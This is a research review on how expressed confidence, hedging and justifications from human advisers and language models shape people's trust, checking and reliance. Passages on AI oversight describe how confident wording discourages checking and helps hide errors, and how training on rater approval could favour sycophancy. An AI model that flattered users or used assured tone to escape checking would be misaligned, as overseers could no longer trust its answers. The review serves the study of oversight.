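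Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advice that gave a probability or a range of scores. They rated a 57% chance of a win above a flat prediction that the team would win. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's account of the paper, reports that saying a team would "probably" win earned lower ratings than saying it would win, while an adviser who claimed to be very confident got higher ratings. It also reports that in one of the studies where people chose between two advisers, 82.4% picked the second adviser when that adviser gave approximate probabilities and the first made flat predictions. When the advisers swapped styles, only 16.2% picked the second.

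Most of these results concern what people thought of the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people acted on it, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made a forecast, such as the total points in a football game, then saw one from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. Most then chose which of the two forecasts to submit for a possible bonus. Some participants saw only the adviser's best guess, such as 45 points. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

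In all but one study, people who saw the interval were more likely to use the advice, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This is possibly because nobody can know exactly how a game will end, so an adviser who admits this is more credible. People may also check their own forecast against the interval and defer to the adviser if it falls outside. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so an interval can make poor advice more persuasive too.

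These findings can be reconciled with Price and Stone's, because people may like an adviser to give a number and still prefer a high one. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and students preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 studies, people preferred uncertain advice to a flat prediction more strongly when the probability was higher. A precise figure such as 57% may also suggest that the adviser has done some work, while the word "probably" does not.

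People may be unusually willing to accept uncertain advice about sport, because they know that the better team sometimes loses. An adviser who gives a 57% chance that the Suez Canal opened in a particular year is admitting ignorance of a settled fact, and judges might treat that more like "I am not sure". The experiments with games, scores and other forecasts do not establish how people would respond to uncertainty about such facts.

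### Judges who distrust certainty

Some people take high confidence as a bad sign. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who did badly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought a moderately confident forecaster more expert. The reversal among high scorers appeared both when people evaluated one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, in settings including financial advice, product performance and sport. It disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain.

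This fits the idea that reflective people ask how sure anybody could reasonably be. Asking this protects them from an adviser who is certain about next year's share prices, but it protects them less when a question seems to have a definite answer that an expert would know. Enjoying hard thinking does not seem to be enough protection. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, were if anything more inclined to prefer the overconfident adviser. Pulford and colleagues found no relation between need for cognition and persuasion in the experiments where they measured it.

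Older experiments that Wesson reviews also found limits to the appeal of confidence. In a 1971 study by London and colleagues, women considering a legal case were most persuaded by a moderately confident speaker, and listeners became more antagonistic as the speaker grew more confident. The study used only one case and included no men. Zarnoth and Sniezek later found that a confident speaker did better than a less confident one when the argument was strong, but worse when it was weak. Judges who can see that an argument is weak may find it less persuasive when the speaker is confident.

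Palmeira and Heath found that when an adviser makes several predictions, judges also see more expertise if the adviser's confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An adviser can therefore seem more expert by being less confident on average but more variable. This cue is sensible, because the adviser in the table who always says "certain" gives the judge no way to tell good answers from bad, and the judge can notice that without checking any answers. But an adviser could also vary the wording at random, saying "certain" with 56 of the 100 answers regardless of which were right. The word would again imply only a 60% chance of being right, and the judge would have to check how some of the answers turned out to discover this.

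## Calibration and what changes when judges can check an adviser

The confidence heuristic implies that advisers gain by sounding sure. The *calibration hypothesis* is that overconfidence backfires once judges see the adviser's mistakes, because people trust advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy. Both ideas lead to the same prediction when judges know nothing about an adviser's record. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) suggest in *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know* that these judges assume confidence indicates accuracy until they have evidence about the adviser's calibration.

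The two advisers in the previous section's table show why a confident mistake is informative. In every 100 answers, one adviser gives 8 wrong answers marked "certain", while the other, who always says "certain", gives 40. Suppose a judge thinks the two are equally likely to be giving the advice. After one confident mistake, the judge should put the chance that it is the always-certain adviser at 40/48, or 83%. A confident correct answer would raise that chance only from 50% to 56%, and a mistake marked "unsure" would rule out the always-certain adviser.

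### Witnesses who make mistakes

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested the hypothesis with fictional witnesses. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. When the key witness made no mistakes, students found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one. When the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room, they found the confident witness less credible.

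In the second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an unsure witness who disagreed about a car accident. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. They then preferred the unsure witness. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so people were using them to decide how much a witness's confidence meant in general.

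Tracking calibration seems to be harder than noticing confidence or accuracy. In the four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only adults used calibration, the relationship between the two.

Overconfidence does not always backfire, even when everybody can see that the adviser performed poorly. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task with a cash prize. Some read statements in which one candidate predicted a very good score on a practice round and the other predicted a below-average score. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds, one with an expansive posture and a firm voice, the other hunched and quiet. At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the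 viewers chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of the readers chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one.

Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. The candidate on video had never claimed to have done well, so the low score contradicted nothing the candidate had said. In a later experiment, a confident manner did backfire when it was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out false. Written advice can also sound assured without giving a probability of being right. If people treat an assured tone in writing as they treated a confident manner in the videos, a chatbot that writes "I am 95% sure" risks more from a mistake than one that only writes in an assured tone.

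### Guessing weights from photographs

The witness experiments used short invented stories and didn't reward people for judging well. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied confidence and accuracy separately in a task with prizes for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, looked at head-and-shoulders photographs and estimated each person's weight by dividing 100% probability among 14 ten-pound ranges. They then saw which range an adviser favoured and how sure the adviser was, and could revise their estimates. The researchers told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, which probably helps explain why the average weight of advice was 0.71, far above the 0.39 typical of such experiments.

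Each participant had one fictional adviser, whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. On the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by at least two ranges, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Participants gave advice from accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and advice from inaccurate ones 0.54, while the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Confidence did affect how participants rated their advisers at the end. As the calibration hypothesis predicts, they rated confident advisers as more credible than unsure ones when the advisers were accurate (an average of 4.00 versus 3.67), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

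The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser had been. Some got this feedback free after every photograph, some could buy it for one lottery ticket, and some never got it. A perfect estimate earned two tickets.

| Feedback | Weight of advice, confident and unsure advisers | Weight of advice, accurate and inaccurate advisers |
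|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 and 0.63 (not significant) | 0.82 and 0.53 (significant) |
| None | 0.93 and 0.60 (significant) | 0.77 and 0.79 (not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 and 0.54 (significant) | No significant difference |

Without feedback, people almost fully adopted a confident adviser's estimate, whether or not it was right. When they later rated their advisers' accuracy, the accurate and inaccurate ones both averaged 3.2. People who received free feedback gave accurate advisers an average of 4.8 and inaccurate ones 2.0.

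Even with free feedback, people gave an average weight of 0.53 to advisers who were wrong about every photograph. That average includes the first photograph, when nobody had yet seen a mistake, but even if everyone had fully adopted the first estimate, the weight for the other four would have averaged 0.41. Perhaps people thought that an adviser who had seen a full-body picture must know something.

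These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, whose students preferred an overconfident financial adviser despite seeing how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues point out that the two financial advisers always predicted the same direction and were right on 18 of the 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser stated probabilities about 15 percentage points higher, such as 80% instead of 65%, and so came closer to the actual outcome on those 18 stocks. Clients had to look at the whole record to notice the overconfidence, whereas the advisers in the weight experiments were either always right or always wrong. Most real advisers, including language models, have mixed records, so judges may need to see many outcomes before they can recognize overconfidence.

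### Confidence and the decision to check

When people had to pay for feedback, only 44% bought any. People with an unsure adviser bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five opportunities, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often people bought feedback.

Declining to buy feedback may have been reasonable. It cost one ticket, half the most anyone could earn on a photograph, and it came after the final estimate, so it could help only with later ones. It also makes sense for a judge who can check only some answers to check those most likely to be wrong, which are the unsure ones if the adviser is well calibrated. But a judge who checks mainly the unsure answers will rarely discover that an adviser is not well calibrated.

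This weakens the calibration hypothesis as a reason to expect that judges will punish overconfidence. Confidence makes unchecked advice more persuasive, and it also makes people less likely to check, which would help an adviser hide errors. The purchases amount to checking 32% of an unsure adviser's answers and 13% of a confident adviser's. If both advisers were wrong 10% of the time, judges who checked at those rates would find about one mistake in every 32 answers from the unsure adviser and one in every 79 from the confident one.

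People who bought feedback gave confident and unsure advisers almost identical weights, 0.67 and 0.68, while those who bought none gave them 0.83 and 0.42. Feedback may not explain this difference, because people chose whether to buy it, and the buyers may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with. The comparison between free feedback and no feedback is more reliable because the researchers assigned those conditions at random.

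In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) used a visual task and found that a judge's own confidence also affects whether they look for more information. If a confident adviser makes the judge feel surer, the judge may have another reason not to check.

### Trusting an adviser less than one follows them

In Sah and colleagues' second study, people's ratings of an adviser's credibility correlated only weakly (0.20) with how far they moved towards the advice. When people could buy feedback, they rated accurate advisers as more credible than inaccurate ones, and confidence had no significant effect on the ratings. Yet confident advisers had more influence on people's estimates.

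The same gap appears when comparing people who could verify a confident adviser's accuracy with people who could not. People rated the confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 4.41 with free feedback and 3.54 without it, so they did not fully assume that confidence meant accuracy. But people without feedback gave the advice a weight of 0.89, no lower than the 0.84 among people who had seen the adviser get every answer right.

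Sah and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect people's conscious opinions of an adviser, while changes in their estimates also reflect influences they do not notice. A simpler possibility, which Sah and colleagues also mention, is that people had no better information. Someone can doubt an adviser and still think the adviser's guess is better than their own. Either way, a survey of how much users trust a chatbot could understate how much its answers affect what they do.

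### Judges who never learn the answer

Judges who get no feedback can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use an *agreement-in-confidence* heuristic, in which agreement raises their trust in an adviser and disagreement lowers it, and the change is larger when they were sure of their own answer.

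The heuristic works if the judge and the adviser make independent errors. On a question with two possible answers, a judge who is right with probability *a* and an adviser who is right with probability *b* will agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. The difference grows on questions where the judge is surer. If the judge is right on 95% of those, the rates are 77% and 59%. Giving these questions more weight therefore makes it easier to tell the advisers apart.

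Pescetelli and Yeung tested this by asking people which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Participants then heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could change their answer. Half learned after each trial whether their final answer was wrong. In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Even without feedback, people were more influenced by accurate and well-calibrated advisers. This shows that judges can learn something about an adviser without seeing the right answers, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from feedback.

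The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant on only 60% of trials, because it corrected about five in six of the participant's mistakes. Another was right only 60% of the time but agreed on 80% of trials, because it repeated five in six of those mistakes. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far advisers swayed participants, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, though people still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

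In the third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed more when the participant was confident and another when the participant was unsure. Without feedback, participants placed more trust in the adviser who agreed more when they were confident than in one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. With feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they were unsure, and who gave them more information beyond what they already believed.

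Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar pattern with AI advice. People predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In the first 20 cases, which people generally felt confident about, the model gave the majority's answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Nobody learned the outcomes, and the model's rate of agreement affected how much people relied on it in the next ten cases. In a second experiment, people learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases. They then relied mostly on that figure, and past agreement no longer mattered much.

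Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found a much smaller effect. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and the algorithm agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. The amount of agreement had almost no effect on how much they relied on the algorithm later, although more agreement made them more confident when they received no feedback. The results may be compatible, because people were less sure about the hard cases, and under the heuristic, agreement on those cases should teach them little about the algorithm. Fogliato and colleagues had also told participants that the algorithm was well calibrated.

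The heuristic depends on how well the judge's confidence tracks their accuracy. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment where people tried to pick the human-written text from pairs in which a model had written the other. Those who received no feedback did worst when they were most certain, getting fewer than half of those answers right. If such a judge is right 40% of the time when certain, then by the formula above they would agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 44% of these questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 48%. They would therefore trust the worse adviser more. The adviser's confidence may also influence the judge's, since *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence tends to move into line with an AI system's.

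If raters judge this way, training on their approval will favour sycophancy (telling people what they already believe), because a model risks losing approval when it corrects a rater's confident mistake. When users return to the same system, it can also gain influence over later questions by agreeing with them. Pescetelli and Yeung found that advisers who usually agreed with people had more influence even when they disagreed. This effect would matter less for raters who do not know which model wrote each answer, because they cannot build trust in a particular one.

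### Feedback in AI oversight

Some AI work can be checked soon afterward with little effort. A program runs or crashes, and a forecast of next month's prices proves right or wrong within weeks. This feedback is still noisier than in the weight experiments, because a program can pass its tests and contain a serious flaw, and one failed forecast is weak evidence against an adviser who gave it a 70% chance. But a developer who records many outcomes can compare the system's confidence with its accuracy, and a system that often sounded too confident would lose credibility.

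Much everyday oversight is like the condition in which people had to buy feedback. A user could look up a cited court case, or a programmer could read every line of a change before accepting it, but both take time. How much time depends partly on the justification that comes with the answer. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that people will check least when the system sounds sure. An organisation could counter this by checking answers chosen at random, as the conference organiser could with the schedule.

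For other decisions, the outcome comes late or never. Lu and Yin mention long-term investments, which take years to evaluate, and college admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done. Sah and colleagues note that political candidates and management consultants often make predictions that are too vague or too distant to test. Policy advice from an AI system has the same problem, and so do many research judgements. If a laboratory abandons a project on a system's advice, nobody finds out whether the project would have worked. Raters who compare two answers to such a question without learning the outcome are in the condition without feedback, where confidence had its largest effect.

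Correcting a system may also make people more sceptical of it, but perhaps only where answers are clearly right or wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people who gave a system corrective feedback on objective questions came to trust it less, whether or not it improved. Trust did not fall when the feedback was a matter of opinion.

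Experiments on AI advice can give participants feedback that users would not get. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) cautions that participants in its user study learned after each question whether the model had been right, and so could judge its reliability without looking at its confidence scores. Users who never learn whether the model was right might rely on those scores more.

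Trust that people form with feedback can carry over to questions where they get no feedback. After the first five photographs in Sah and colleagues' first study, participants saw five more without learning the true weights. Every adviser's estimate was now correct, but advisers with a bad record still had less influence. Conversely, people who come to trust an AI system because it writes code that works may go on trusting its policy advice, even if that advice is much less reliable.

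## Confidence expressed by language models

A language model's confidence can take four forms, which often disagree. Its *internal probability* is how likely it was to produce a given answer, which users normally don't see. Its *stated percentage* is the number it writes when asked how likely the answer is to be right. Its *hedging words* are phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Its *tone* across the whole answer can sound sure without any number or any word like "certainly", as it did when the chatbot firmly told the patient there was no malpractice.

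Researchers measure a model's internal probability on a multiple-choice question by recording how likely it was to write A, B, C or D next and rescaling the four figures to add up to 100%. This works badly if the model reasons in writing first. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has just written that the answer should be C is very likely to choose C, however weak the reasoning was.

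*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out. The models' internal probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of their choices were right. When asked separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the models gave estimates much closer to the truth. Yet they rarely showed doubt during the task, asking for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

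Stated percentages can also be less reliable than a model's internal probabilities. In models such as the small Gemma-3-4B, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated percentages 25 to 60 points above internal probabilities on the same questions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated percentages to a small set of model components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them greatly improved calibration. A model can therefore contain better information about its own errors than it gives the user.

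### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

An adviser that is right 80% of the time and says "80% sure" about every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help a judge tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For that, the adviser needs *discrimination*, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

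Michael, BenShushan and colleagues published their analysis plan, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions.

To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also gave the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these estimates with official life tables. The average estimate was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true chance was 92.0%.

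People show the same pattern, partly for a statistical reason. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The pattern still matters for oversight because a judge often cannot check the answers to questions that are hard for a model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5% and their true chance of success 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models.

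Newer models vary widely in how closely their stated probabilities match outcomes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated a Brier score for each, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing among four options and always stating 25%.

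The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so accuracy alone does not explain its result. Its confidence must have been higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, and it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and only mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Calibration also depends on the prompt. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) improved calibration in every model it tested by changing how it asked for confidence.

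A model's estimates of its own chances of success can be informative even for problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates partly predicted which of these it would settle (AUC 0.714).

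### What people infer from the wording

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares the confidence people infer with the model's internal probability. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how closely people's confidence in the model's answers matches actual accuracy and how closely the model's internal confidence does. The *discrimination gap* is how much better the internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones than people do.

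The main experiments had 301 participants, who each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In the first experiment, participants read the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. They mostly overestimated this probability on the multiple-choice questions. Their estimates were also only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

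In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. People's confidence rose with both the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, inspired more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of how sure the model was. Yet longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

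Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that words its answers to reflect its confidence, by keeping only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person which answer is right. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

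A model's expressed confidence is also more reliable in some languages than in others. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to express certainty or doubt when answering exam questions in five languages. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% or 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. The Llama models were wrong far more often.

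In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were hedges, but this may not protect Japanese speakers from relying too much on its answers. In an experiment, bilingual people saw the start of an answer to a difficult geography question, such as "I think it's...", and said whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, possibly because Japanese speakers often hedge by convention, which makes a hedge a weaker sign of doubt.

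Rathi and colleagues estimate how often someone would rely on a confident wrong answer by multiplying the model's error rate by the reliance rate. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They did not observe this behaviour directly, because the two rates come from different questions and participants never saw a complete answer. They also cite earlier evidence that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers that claim certainty, so leaving out any mention of confidence also affects reliance.

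### Confident judgements that people reject

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), people's verdicts were further from those of a fictitious AI lie detector when it was more confident, especially when it accused someone of lying. The 373 participants saw short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, each with the system's verdict on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), where scores further from zero were more confident. Participants learned that the system was either 54% or 89% accurate, then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

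The scale itself could produce some of this effect. A participant who always settles halfway between the midpoint and the system's mark will be 2 points from the system when its mark is 4 points from the midpoint, and 23 points away when its mark is 46 points from the midpoint, despite giving it equal weight both times. But the scale is symmetrical, so it cannot explain why people resisted the system more when it called an account a lie than when it called one true. Their verdicts averaged 19 points closer to the truthful end than the system's in the first case, and 5 points closer to the lying end in the second.

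This resistance made people less accurate. The better system had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, while the people it advised had an AUC of 0.76.

Several differences from the medical and trivia experiments could explain why the AI's confidence did not persuade participants. They could read each account and judge it themselves, and those who thought people were better lie detectors than the AI moved further from its verdicts, although the correlations were small. Accusing someone of lying also has negative social consequences, and Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a good reason not to. Certainty about whether a stranger is lying may look like overconfidence, as a forecast made with certainty did to Palmeira and Heath's more reflective participants. Participants also knew the system's accuracy, and they moved further from its most confident verdicts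 when it was only 54% accurate.

The studies differ in all these respects, so they do not show which matters most. But confidence is more likely to persuade an overseer who has no independent opinion, no record of the system's accuracy and no social reason to resist its conclusions.

### Whether hedging helps people tell right from wrong

Hedges can make people better at spotting wrong answers or just make them trust every answer less. The table shows the difference using invented acceptance rates for a system that answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without hedges, people accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Hedging an answer lowers its acceptance rate by 40 percentage points, whether it is right or wrong.

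| Where the hedges go | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 70% | 78 |
| On a random half of the answers | 70% | 50% | 66 |
| On 10% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones | 86% | 38% | 81 |

Hedges placed at random lower trust in right and wrong answers equally, while well-placed hedges mostly stop people from accepting wrong answers. People respond to each hedge the same way in both cases, so the benefit comes entirely from which answers the model hedges.

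Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people who judged recorded moves from their puzzle. When people saw only the model's usual messages, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). The researchers then added precise descriptions of the chosen pieces, and hedges on moves they knew to be wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct ones. But a real system doesn't know which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished errors from correct moves, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions.

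GPT-5.6 Sol's stated percentages would also be a poor guide to which answers to hedge. On the questions with buried evidence in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, it gave 123 answers with at least 60% confidence. Only five of these were below 90%, and four of the five were wrong. Another 22 answers at 90% or above were wrong, so hedging every answer below 90% would have flagged only 4 of the 26 errors.

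Even randomly placed hedges improved people's accuracy in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The experiment's 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI less often than a group that saw no hedges (74.8% vs. 80.9% of the time) and got more questions right (72.8% vs. 63.9%). Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

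This is probably because participants could check the answers. In the group that saw "I'm not sure", people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was right, but a search could help participants find out. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, people could mostly rely only on the model's explanation and their own knowledge.

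People still relied too much on the AI when it hedged in the first person. When it gave a wrong answer with such a hedge, 48% of people agreed with it, compared with 56% when the same group saw a wrong answer without one. Only 35% of people with no AI gave that wrong answer. They got 74.2% of all the questions right, slightly more than the group with hedges.

The benefit also depended on how often the AI was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. With effects of that size, randomly placed hedges would reduce people's accuracy for any system that is right more than about 74% of the time. The more accurate the system, the better targeted its hedges must be to improve people's accuracy.

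Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions with answers from a version of GPT-4o. One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step (a "relation" in the paper), and a fourth saw shading on the individual words the model was less sure of.

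Shading some of the words in the answer increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose from 52% to 57% when the AI was wrong and from 83% to 89% when it was right, so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling when it was right. Perhaps the shading made the unshaded words look reliable.

The diagram didn't change agreement significantly, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, it discouraged the checking that probably made hedges useful in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated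 the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not have caused these effects.

General warnings resemble a hedge on every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that these warnings lowered people's trust in language models for health information but did not change how confident people were in deciding when to rely on the models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters who check facts relied too much on an AI when shown its verdict and confidence score, but not when shown only search results and evidence.

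Hedging therefore helps people tell right answers from wrong ones when the model hedges mainly on wrong answers, or when the hedges prompt people to check and checking is easy. Otherwise it mostly lowers trust. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while the impersonal wording did not lower it. Developers who judge a model by how much people like using it may therefore be reluctant to keep the first wording, even though it did the most to reduce overreliance.

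## Justifications that help a judge check and justifications that only persuade

A justification can encourage a judge to check an answer by making the check easier, for instance by naming the page of a contract that settles the question. It can also discourage checking by making the answer seem more likely to be right. Many justifications do both.

Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and would lose 10 by accepting a wrong one. A check that catches every error is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the judge. The table shows what the judge does with three versions of the answer, and the resulting average loss if the chance of error really is 20%.

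| Version | Perceived chance of error | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Does the judge check? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 20% | 2 | 3 | No | 2 |
| Makes checking easier | 20% | 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Makes checking easier and reassures | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | No | 2 |

In the last row, the judge could check easily but sees no reason to, and so is no better off than with no justification. When a check costs 1, the judge stops checking once they think the chance of error is below 10%.

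Reassurance does no harm if the answer is as likely to be right as the justification suggests. If the chance of error is 5%, the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.5, which is less than the loss from checking. Reassurance becomes a problem when justifications for wrong answers are as reassuring as those for right ones. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Expressed confidence on its own can only reassure, because it gives the judge nothing to check. In Sah and colleagues' study, people bought less feedback when the adviser sounded sure.

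### Explanations that raised acceptance

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight early studies that seemed to show people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. They found that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People could have improved that much just by deferring to the AI more often, without learning anything from its explanations.

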